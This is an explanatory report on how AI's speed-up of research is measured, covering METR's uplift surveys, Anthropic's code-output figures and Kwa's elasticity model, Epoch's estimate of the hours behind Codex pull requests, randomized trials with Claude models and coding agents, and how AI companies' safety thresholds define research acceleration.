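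The value questions also allowed a comparison within each person's answers. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half its value in one month without AI, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR had also expected people to name more copies than months, because splitting work among several people is less efficient, but did not clearly find this. Respondents probably had no precise figure in mind, and part of the spread from 1.4 to 2 comes from the wording of the questions.

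These checks can catch careless answers but not a shared mistake. If everyone overestimated their uplift by the same factor on every question, the answers would still agree with one another.

METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured uplift, and METR leans weakly toward the explanation that this made them more realistic. They may instead have overcorrected, or do work on which AI helps less. Self-selection may also play a part, since METR's staff and contacts responded at a much higher rate than strangers.

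METR then examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. Another seemed to have agents completing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two. METR confirmed none of the seven claims, but its reviewers knew which claims they were checking, and extreme answers have little influence on a median.

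The median survey respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a large uplift, but METR considers it weak evidence because an AI model guessed the salaries from each person's employer and location, and because an employee's answer may not reflect what the tools are worth to the employer. METR suggests that a future survey take AI away from respondents for a month with some probability. This would give them a reason to answer carefully, and if researchers also measured the work done in that month, they would again have a randomized comparison.

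### Why people report more speed than value

In an example based on one from METR, a researcher starts using AI to make small websites, which would take 30 times as long by hand. The websites take up 10% of the working week, and AI does not speed up the other 90%. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed uplift of 3.9.

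Without AI, however, the researcher would have skipped the website rather than spend three working weeks on it, and would have done something else with those four hours. The website's value depends on how long they would have been willing to spend on it. If they would have spent at most ten hours, it is worth about ten hours of their other work. The week is then worth 36 + 10 = 46 hours of ordinary work instead of 40, a value uplift of 1.15.

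Cunningham and Whitfill generalize this with a demand curve, which shows how much of a task someone would do depending on how long it takes. The value gained when a task becomes faster is the area under the curve between the old time and the new time. Multiplying the time saved per task by the number of tasks done with AI gives a rectangle that covers this area and usually much more. For tasks that nobody did when they took the old amount of time, the rectangle can be larger than the true gain by any factor. One example is the personal apps that one of them began making. Earlier AI tools had already reduced the work, but he still did not think it was worth the effort.

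The argument assumes that people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. If they misjudge this, they may move toward tasks on which AI saves little time, and speed uplift on the new mix of tasks could even be lower than value uplift. METR's survey found an uplift of 3 for speed and at most 2 for value. METR was surprised that the gap was not larger, because it had expected more people to have switched to very different work.

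Records of AI use can be distorted in the same way. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for kinds of task that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that Claude cut the time for these tasks by 80%, making them five times as fast. A standard formula, 0.11 × ln 5, converts this to a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high because the 80% describes only the requests that people brought to Claude. Someone may have it translate a paragraph they would otherwise have left untranslated, without getting any faster at the translation they already did.

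### Self-reports inside Anthropic

Uplift inside the companies that build AI matters most for AI research, and staff surveys are one of the few sources of evidence on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The surveys Anthropic had reported for two earlier models each covered fewer than 20 people.

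Anthropic asked about the kinds of project that people would have worked on regardless of AI, which should exclude work like the websites, but respondents may have included it anyway. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys have tended to think of all the tasks they now do, which pushes their answers up. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four, partly because of METR's findings.

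The company also described work that would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company had never thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so this estimate overstates their value.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge a team's gains better than the people using the tools. It has not tested whether managers' estimates are more accurate.

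### From lines of code to researcher uplift

*When AI builds itself* also reports that Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) covered the report on June 4, so the second-quarter figure leaves out most of June.

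Anthropic wrote that 8 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and ignores quality. In July, Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold rise would imply if the code were as good as before. The simplest version is the earlier formula for researcher uplift:

U = M^β

M, the factor by which code output rose, is 8. Kwa sets β, the share of time spent on coding before AI, at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. He also assumes that AI gives no help with other work. The result is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

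This formula fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments and reading results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. As σ rises, one can replace the other more easily, and σ = 1 gives the simple formula. The general version, called a constant-elasticity production function, is:

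U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is how many times as much code a researcher writes in an hour of coding. Anthropic did not publish g, but it can be inferred from M. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most value, then:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

M and g differ because people change how much time they spend on code. If σ is 0.5, more code is of limited use without more of everything else, so researchers move time out of coding until it takes up just 17% of their time. An eightfold rise in code output then requires an hour of coding to yield 23 times as much, and their uplift is 2.75. If σ is 2, they move time into coding until it takes up 83% of their time. The same rise in output then requires an hour of coding to yield only 4.8 times as much, and their uplift is 2.91.

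So a fourfold change in σ hardly changes the answer. Two effects of raising σ nearly cancel each other. With M held at 8, a higher σ means that more of the extra code came from longer hours of coding and less from faster coding, which lowers the estimate. But a given increase in coding speed is also worth more when code can replace other work, which raises it. Close to σ = 1, the combined effect is approximately:

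change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M = e², about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to this by coincidence, so the cancellation does not make code output a robust measure in general.

An eightfold rise in code output also rules out σ = 0, because output could then at most double, no matter how fast coding became. Even with σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take up 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible.

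An error in β would still distort the estimate. The simple formula would give 1.87 if coding had taken up 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.29 if it had taken up 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its staff spent their time before coding agents.

### Is eight times as much code worth eight times as much?

In the simple formula, researcher uplift falls below 2 if the line count overstates the increase in useful code by more than a factor of two. This could happen in several ways.

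AI might write longer code for the same function. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa calculates that their changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a rough central estimate of 1.83 leaves about 4.4, and the simple formula then gives 2.1. The trial used much older models, so it is only weak evidence of how verbose Claude was in 2026.

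Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the increase, because most of it came after AI was already writing the majority of the code. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Verbosity could explain that later growth only if the newer models were far wordier than the ones just before them, and Kwa's impression is that they are not.

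AI may also speed up routine coding more than coding where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa modeled this by assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on routine code, so if AI made routine coding eight times as fast, it would make high-stakes coding twice as fast. For mixes of the two that he considers plausible, researcher uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66. Adding the verbosity correction lowers this to between 1.84 and 2.08.

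Some of the new code may be barely useful. People at METR have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check. Kwa argues that such work must have some minimum value. If someone chooses to spend an hour using AI on a task that would take 25 hours by hand, the task should be worth at least as much as an hour of writing important code by hand, or 1/25 of what the 25 hours would suggest. This minimum is very low, and it holds only if people choose their tasks well.

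Engineers may use AI more than is useful, either because directing an agent can be more enjoyable than planning an experiment or because they overestimate how much AI helps. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, whereas verbosity should inflate the count by a more constant factor. The extra code also has to be reviewed, and Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. If engineers do this review in hours they used to spend on research decisions, the assumption that other work continues as before is too generous.

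The average also depends on how many people are counted. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If sales staff began making small changes with AI, the average would probably fall. If occasional contributors stopped contributing, it would rise without anyone producing more. Kwa thinks neither effect is likely to be large.

Kwa concludes that researcher uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple formula's result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and about half of it has very little value, the true increase in code is closer to a factor of 2.5, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of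 1.6.

Rush's corrections are modest and each is consistent with the evidence, so an uplift above 2 is plausible but far from established. Having reviewers judge how much of an independent sample of merged code was needed would help more than refining the model further.

### From researcher uplift to faster AI progress

If computing power stays the same, Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.83 means that AI R&D goes 1.77 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule, and Rush's estimate of 1.6 means it goes 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which under the simple formula requires a little over 12 times as much useful code.

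These results depend on the rule's exponent for researchers' work, 0.55, which is a guess. With an exponent of 0.4, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5, and with 0.7 by slightly more than 2. The choice of exponent can therefore determine whether the same code figures imply a doubling, which is how Anthropic's safety policy defines its threshold.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that its progress had sped up by well under a factor of two. Kwa notes that this does not contradict his estimate, because he is estimating researcher uplift and the company was describing overall progress. He still finds the situation alarming. AI companies' computing power was roughly tripling each year, which by the same rule multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.6 annually. If computing power rose eightfold and researcher uplift reached 3.5, progress would be about five times as fast,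 with AI assistance accounting for only a factor of two.

### Forty-five times as much code

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies submit before selling shares to the public. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes a far higher figure from an amended version dated November 2. In the third quarter of 2026, the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

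The new number looks like an update of the old one, since both compare recent code per person with 2024. But the earlier report counted lines merged, while the filing gives the "volume" of code contributed, which might include other code or be measured differently. The two numbers may also be based on different definitions of an engineer. If the measures are the same, output per engineer rose by a factor of more than five in one quarter, after rising by a factor of 1.4 in the quarter before. That could reflect better agents, a change in how Anthropic counts, or a large amount of code that nobody would have written before.

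Even if all of it were useful, Kwa's method would no longer give a clear estimate. At M = 45, ln M is 3.8, far from 2, and near σ = 1 the estimate is about 40 times as sensitive to σ as it was at M = 8. The table shows the results of Kwa's formulas for both figures, with β = 0.5.

| Elasticity σ | Researcher uplift at 8× code | Researcher uplift at 45× code | Share of time on coding at 45× | AI R&D acceleration at 45× |
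| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 96% | 4.0 |

The estimates of researcher uplift now differ by a factor of more than three. Data on how people spend their time would help to choose between the rows, and a company could easily tell whether its engineers spend 4% or 96% of their week on code.

All three rows imply that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress, but only if 45 times as much code means 45 times as much useful code of the same kind as before. That assumption is harder to believe here than it was for the smaller figure. Kwa warned that if coding became fast enough, researchers would no longer have time to read their agents' code, which could become more bloated. In the simple formula, the implied acceleration drops below 2 if the count overstates useful code by a factor of about 3.6.

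### Estimating the hours behind OpenAI's code

Lines of code are a crude measure of output, because a long change can take less work than a short one. The research organization Epoch AI instead estimated how long each change would have taken by hand. It studied the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. About 500 accounts contributed 7,524 merged pull requests during that period, and Epoch focused on 41 core contributors.

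Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read a description of each pull request and a sample of its code. Each estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate, divided the hours evenly among the days when the contributor had saved work on the change, and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

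| Quarter | Days worked, all 41 people | Days with 12 or more estimated hours | Days with 24 or more estimated hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so days with more output than that suggest that AI did much of the work. The share of such days rose from 2% to 8.2% in a year, with most of the rise in 2026. The 2% is only two days out of 101, but the 90% intervals for the first and last quarters (0.7% to 5.8% and 6.8% to 9.9%) do not overlap. However, these intervals treat each day as independent, even though all the days come from the same 41 people.

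Epoch's method of assigning hours to days could produce some impossible days even without AI. An engineer who works on a change for four ten-hour days and saves it only on the last would appear to have done 40 hours of work in one day. Epoch could not check its assignments against the hours people actually worked. This error should not create a rising trend unless people changed when they save their work, but agents might well have caused such a change.

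The models' estimates largely matched on which changes were bigger, with correlations of at least 0.95, but not on how long the changes would take. For the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. METR had tested a similar method on full records of agent sessions and found that the models' estimates were within a factor of two or three of people's. Epoch gave the models only the finished changes, so METR's result doesn't show how accurate Epoch's estimates were. When Epoch gave the models more time to reason on 20 pull requests, the typical estimate moved by only about 10%.

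An error of constant size would change the percentages but not the direction of the trend. The error may also have grown, which would be more serious. If AI-written code became longer over the year without doing more, models that estimate effort from the code could have counted the extra length as extra work.

The estimate also doesn't compare these engineers' output with what they would have done without AI. They would have built less, or built it differently, so Epoch treats the estimated hours only as an upper limit on the time saved. The contributors were developing a software product, which is a narrower job than AI research, so a company that used this method to judge research acceleration would still need to know how much of its researchers' work never appears in a pull request.

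## Late 2026: trials on research work

Surveys and code counts can't measure how much finished research results from faster coding. Two randomized trials published in late 2026 tested research work directly, and their results seem at first to conflict. In METR's pilot, people improving a script for training AI models took a little over half as long to reach the same result with a newer model. In Anthropic's trial, social scientists who received a coding agent started more projects, but any rise in finished papers was too small to distinguish from chance.

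### Two models and one script

Becker and colleagues explained that METR had dropped its earlier design because too many developers refused to work without AI. In the new pilot, published on November 30, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud of METR gave all participants AI, randomly assigning them to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6.

All participants had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and a faster script lets a team run more experiments on the same computers. Each participant had eight hours of active work. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed factor of 8/4.4, or about 1.8.

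Most earlier trials measured how long people took to finish. The task in this trial has no natural end, because a script can always be made a little faster, so METR instead compared how long each group took to reach the same performance. An example with invented running times shows how this measure behaves.

| Active hours | Script's running time, newer model | Script's running time, older model |
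| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 32 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4.4 | 20 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 6 | 19 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 8 | 18.5 minutes | 20 minutes |

The group with the newer model takes 4.4 hours to cut the script's run time to 20 minutes, and the other group takes eight, so the speed factor is 1.8. But after eight hours, the two scripts' run times differ by only 1.5 minutes. A large saving in time can lead to only a small difference in the final result when the last improvements are the hardest to find.

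The measure is also sensitive to chance when progress has slowed. With a few lucky or unlucky participants, the older model's group could have ended at 19 minutes instead of 20. The other group would then have matched it after six hours, and the speed factor would have been 1.3.

METR published the pilot as a note, a format for unpolished work that gets less review than its main research. The speed uplift of 1.8 is for one script, and a different task could have given a much larger or smaller uplift.

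### What a comparison between models gains and gives up

Heavy AI users have much less reason to refuse a trial in which the worst outcome is a day with an older model. They also can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best, because METR chooses the task. Refusals and withheld tasks were the two main problems with METR's second trial. Researchers could also hide from participants which model they had, which is impossible when one group has no AI.

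Developers in the second trial had trouble reporting their time when they did other work while an agent ran. The pilot's budget of active hours avoided this problem by counting only the person's own working time. The result is therefore a saving of human effort, which may differ from the saving in calendar time. If Fable 5 ran for longer between instructions, for example, the speedup in calendar time might have been less than 1.8 times.

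The price is that the comparison measures only marginal uplift. For any given level of performance, the uplift over no AI is the product of two factors:

(time without AI / time with Fable 5) = (time without AI / time with Opus 4.6) × (time with Opus 4.6 / time with Fable 5)

The pilot estimates the last factor. If a person without AI would have needed 24 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group, the first factor on the right would be 3 and the total uplift 5.5. If that person would have needed eight hours, Opus 4.6 would have been no help, so the first factor would be 1 and the total 1.8. Comparing the two models gives 1.8 in both cases.

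A series of such trials could track progress from one model to the next, but multiplying their results would be valid only if all the trials used the same task and the same level of performance. Later models would eventually leave little to improve in the script, so METR would need a new task.

METR also gave up some of the realism of its earlier trials, in which developers did work they had planned anyway. Shortening a script's running time suits an agent unusually well because the agent can run the script after each change and see at once whether it helped, which isn't possible when choosing a research question. The design also compares different people, so differences in their skill add noise.

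METR calls the runs "hybrid" because a person and an AI worked together. A better hybrid result can mean that the new model helps a person think and code faster, or that it does the whole job while the person watches. The difference matters for AI research because a company has a limited number of researchers but can run as many copies of a self-sufficient agent as its computers allow. Running each model alone on the same script would help distinguish the two cases.

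### Claude Code for 400 social scientists

Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers followed researchers' own projects for six months, rather than testing a single step such as improving a script. They describe their trial as the first randomized evaluation of sustained access to an AI tool in ongoing research. Before the results were in, Anthropic had written that "fast research execution should mean cheap and plentiful discovery", a claim the trial could test.

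Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026 by recruiting quantitative social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. The trial gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another 560 formed the control group and that all of them worked in the United States or Canada. The subscription was worth about $200. Participants answered surveys at the start, after three months and after six months. At six months, 82% of the group with access and 79% of the control group responded.

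The team used cluster randomization, assigning whole departments to one group or the other, according to a Korean news report, *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026). Unlike the Copilot trials, this trial had its outcomes and statistical methods registered in advance.

MIT's business school paid for the trial, and Anthropic provided the accounts and the AI use needed for the analysis. Massenkoff works at Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study, while on leave from MIT. Anthropic therefore had an interest in the outcome, but registering the trial in advance limited the room for choices that would favor the company, and the main result was not especially favorable to it.

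After adjustment for participants' characteristics and earlier output, the group with access started 14% more empirical projects. Its paper count was 3.5% higher, with an interval from 6.4% lower to 14.5% higher. The count combined publicly posted working papers with journal submissions and resubmissions.

Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers, and the two groups scored almost the same, differing by 0.02 standard deviations. The team also estimated how much effort each paper would have taken a capable group using tools from before 2023, and these estimates differed by 0.05 standard deviations. Both differences are compatible with no effect. An AI grader may miss errors that a specialist would catch, so the scores are weaker evidence about quality than blind expert review would be.

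The project count has its own weakness, because participants reported it themselves and knew whether they had received a free tool. An agent can also turn an idle question into a dataset and a few charts in an afternoon. Someone with Claude Code might count this as a project, even though they would never have started it without the tool. Some of the extra projects may therefore be what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks".

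### Having access and using it

송 reports that after six months, 46% of the researchers who received Claude Code regularly used a coding agent, compared with 27% of the control group, so the offer raised regular use by only 19 percentage points. Anthropic found that regular use among the social scientists it surveyed doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October, so the control group was adopting coding agents too.

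Dividing the 3.5% rise in papers from access by the difference in use, as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot, gives a rise of about 18% for each additional regular user. The interval runs from 34% fewer papers to 76% more, so the result provides almost no information about the effect of use, although the estimate for access is useful.

The same division gives a 74% rise in projects started, which is hard to believe. It assumes that access had no effect on people who were not regular users at the end. Some participants probably used Claude Code heavily during the two free months and then stopped, or used it only occasionally. If the offer had raised use by 50 percentage points at its peak, the increase in projects would be 28% per user, which is more plausible. The right divisor is somewhere between the increase in use at the peak and the increase at the end, and it may differ between projects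 and papers.

The control group was not working without AI either. Anthropic compared how often each group used AI for particular steps:

| Step | Given Claude Code | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Robustness checks test whether a result holds under different assumptions. The groups hardly differed in how often they used AI to find ideas or design studies. Even at the steps where Claude Code had the largest effect, it changed the practice of only about one researcher in ten, so a large difference in the average paper would have been surprising.

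After the free months, however, 31% of the group with access paid for the subscription that includes Claude Code, compared with 14% of the control group. People who spend their own money presumably expect some benefit, but METR's first trial showed that programmers can keep using a tool that has slowed them down.

### Why more projects did not become more papers

The trial may have been too small to detect a modest rise in papers. Based on its confidence interval, an increase had to reach about 11% to be statistically significant. If papers had truly risen by 14%, as much as projects, a trial of this precision would have failed to detect the increase about 30% of the time. And 14% is just inside the interval, so the data do not firmly establish that papers rose less than projects.

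Six months is also a short time for a social science project. One that began in April may still have been waiting for data in October, and most of the papers participants submitted in this period must have come from older projects. The paper count therefore mainly measures whether Claude Code helped people finish work already underway. The extra projects could still lead to extra papers in 2027 or later, but researchers abandon many projects, and they seem more likely to abandon those they began on a whim.

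Lyttelton's team favors a third explanation, that coding was not what held most of these researchers back. Among those who did not use coding agents, 56% named getting data as at least a moderate constraint, 49% named writing, and 34% named data cleaning and coding. The team suggests that an agent in a text terminal leads people to ask for code, and that they may not think to ask it to find a dataset or draft a discussion section. The trial did not test this idea, but a new version could do so by changing the interface or training participants in those other uses.

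The participants' accounts fit the bottleneck explanation. Of those given Claude Code, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6% said they had more time to think or write. Kwa's model assumes that people divide their time optimally, so if finished research needs code and writing in fairly fixed proportions, someone whose coding speeds up should move hours to writing. Few of these social scientists seem to have done so, and the higher number of new projects suggests that they spent some of the saved time starting projects. Kwa's assumption may hold better for people who have used agents for years.

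The bottleneck explanation also predicts larger gains for people who spend much of their time coding. An exploratory analysis found this pattern: access to Claude Code raised the paper count by 23.6% among researchers who had spent more time on coding than on writing before the trial, according to 송. The team had not registered this comparison in advance, and a search through enough subgroups will usually turn up a large effect somewhere. Also, given the average effect across the whole sample, if these researchers made up a third of it, the estimate for everyone else would have to be about 5% fewer papers. The bottleneck explanation gives no reason why access should reduce anyone's output.

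### The researchers who already used coding agents

The team also followed 248 social scientists who were using coding agents before the trial began. They outperformed the control group by far more than the people who received access at random did:

| Compared with the control group | Given access at random | Already using agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects started | 14% more | 24% more |
| Papers submitted or posted | 3.5% more | 27% more |
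| Quality score, in standard deviations | 0.02 higher | 0.28 higher |
| Estimated effort, in standard deviations | 0.05 higher | 0.24 higher |

The 248 users had chosen coding agents themselves, and the adjustments remove only the differences that the team measured. Lyttelton's team treats the gap in output between users and non-users as a sign that productive researchers adopt agents earlier. Without the trial, a university might have concluded from this gap that agents raise output by a quarter.

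That is probably right, but the trial can't measure how much of the gap is due to selection. A 27% effect of access lies well outside its interval, but a 27% effect of regular use does not, because the offer led so few people to become regular users. The existing users also had more practice and used AI in more stages of their research, so agents may have helped them more than they helped the newcomers.

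The trial excluded these 248 from randomization, so its estimate applies to researchers who had not adopted agents by March 2026. This avoided asking committed users to give up agents, but it left the effect on those users unmeasured. If people tend to adopt a tool when it suits their work, the effect on social scientists as a whole may be larger than the trial's estimate.

### Learning a new library with AI

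Both of these trials counted what people produced but did not test what they learned. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin examined learning in a trial at Anthropic in early 2026. According to Anthropic, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once.

After a ten-minute warm-up, the engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. The task resembled a self-guided tutorial, with starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. One group had an AI assistant beside the code editor that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. The other group coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about it beforehand, but Shen and Tamkin had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

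The group with AI finished in about 23 minutes and the group without AI in about 25. The p-value of 0.39 implies a confidence interval from roughly seven minutes saved to three minutes lost. On the quiz, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67% (p = 0.01). The groups differed most on questions about finding and explaining errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the task, and Anthropic suspects that fixing them was good practice.

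It may seem odd that an assistant able to write the whole solution saved so little time. Several people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to it. From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the participants who used AI by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
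| Had it debug or check their own code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the hand coders and took slightly less time. This is weak evidence for recommending their approach to everyone, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who understood the material better may have needed only a few conceptual questions. The groups are also very small.

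Anthropic's earlier study of Claude's users found time savings of 80%. Anthropic suggests this is because AI may speed up work people already know how to do, while hindering them from learning new skills. METR's first trial doesn't fit the claim about familiar work well, since AI slowed its developers most on the kinds of task they knew best. The trials differed in tools, tasks and people, so neither refutes the other, but experience alone evidently does not predict who benefits from AI.

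A quiz taken minutes after the task can't show whether the gap lasts, and using a chat assistant for 35 minutes is very different from using an agent for months. If the gap lasts, it matters for research in which people have to notice when an agent's analysis is wrong. It would also distort later measurements of uplift, because people who learned a tool with AI would be slower without it.

### Faster steps and finished research

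METR's 1.8 and the social scientists' 3.5% measure different things. METR measured the time to reach a fixed result on a task that everyone did with the assigned model. Lyttelton's team measured how much a free subscription changed people's total output, though they might not use it. A large effect on task time can therefore lead to almost no change in total output.

Suppose that coding and analysis take up a quarter of the work on a paper, and that an agent makes this part 1.8 times as fast. METR's figure of 1.8 compares two models, so it serves here only as an illustration. If nothing else gets faster, a paper takes 0.75 + 0.25/1.8 = 0.89 times as long as before, and a researcher who spends all the saved time on papers can finish 12.5% more of them. If access leads only 19% of people to use the agent, average output rises by 0.19 × 12.5%, or 2.4%.

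That is close to the 3.5% in the trial, but the trial's interval is wide, so the match is weak evidence. If the agent did all the coding instantly, each user could finish a third more papers, but average output would rise by only 6.3%. The trial needed a rise of about 11% for a statistically significant result, so under these assumptions it would probably have found no clear rise in papers however good Claude Code was at coding.

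Counting finished discoveries across a whole field would capture gains from every stage of research. METR's *Notes* describe an attempt from August 2026, in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked whether public records showed discoveries accelerating in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records can show a change in pace, but without a control group they can't show whether AI caused it, because better funding or a new theoretical idea could have the same effect.

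An AI company would lose less of the gain this way. Most of its technical staff already use agents, much of their work is code, and they can get experimental results in days without waiting for a journal. But computing power could become the bottleneck there, as data and writing were for the social scientists.

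## How AI companies' safety thresholds use evidence of research acceleration

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy with capability thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Most of these thresholds concern how fast a company's models improve or whether AI could replace its researchers. Trials that time people's work don't measure either of these, and the companies have relied instead on tests of their models, staff surveys and benchmark trends. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

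### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives two ways to meet its threshold. One is a model that could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the higher of two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

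The policy illustrates doubling with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means achieving that gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. A doubling that comes entirely from research therefore requires algorithms to improve three times as fast as usual.

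The February 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. If it had meant doubled productivity, the company would arguably have crossed the threshold already, since its research staff had estimated in March that AI multiplied their output by about four.

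The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if models improved by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

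The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if the company's use of it has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The previous version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example, which was easier to check. A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

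| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, replacement | Autonomous ability | Its whole research staff | Security projects, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, outside review |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of capability gains | Expected and fastest sustained pace without much AI help | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Uplift to researchers | Researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
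| OpenAI, Critical | Autonomous ability or pace of progress | Human scientists, or the 2024 pace | Stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Historical rates | Stronger security and a documented safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Autonomous ability | A Google research team | Stronger security still, and a safety case |

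Only OpenAI's High level is a threshold for uplift as the trials use the term. Giving each researcher an equally good assistant would amount to doubling the staff, so the level corresponds roughly to a researcher uplift of 2 in the "parallel" sense. That uplift is much easier to reach than a doubling of AI progress. METR asked technical workers almost the same question in its spring survey.

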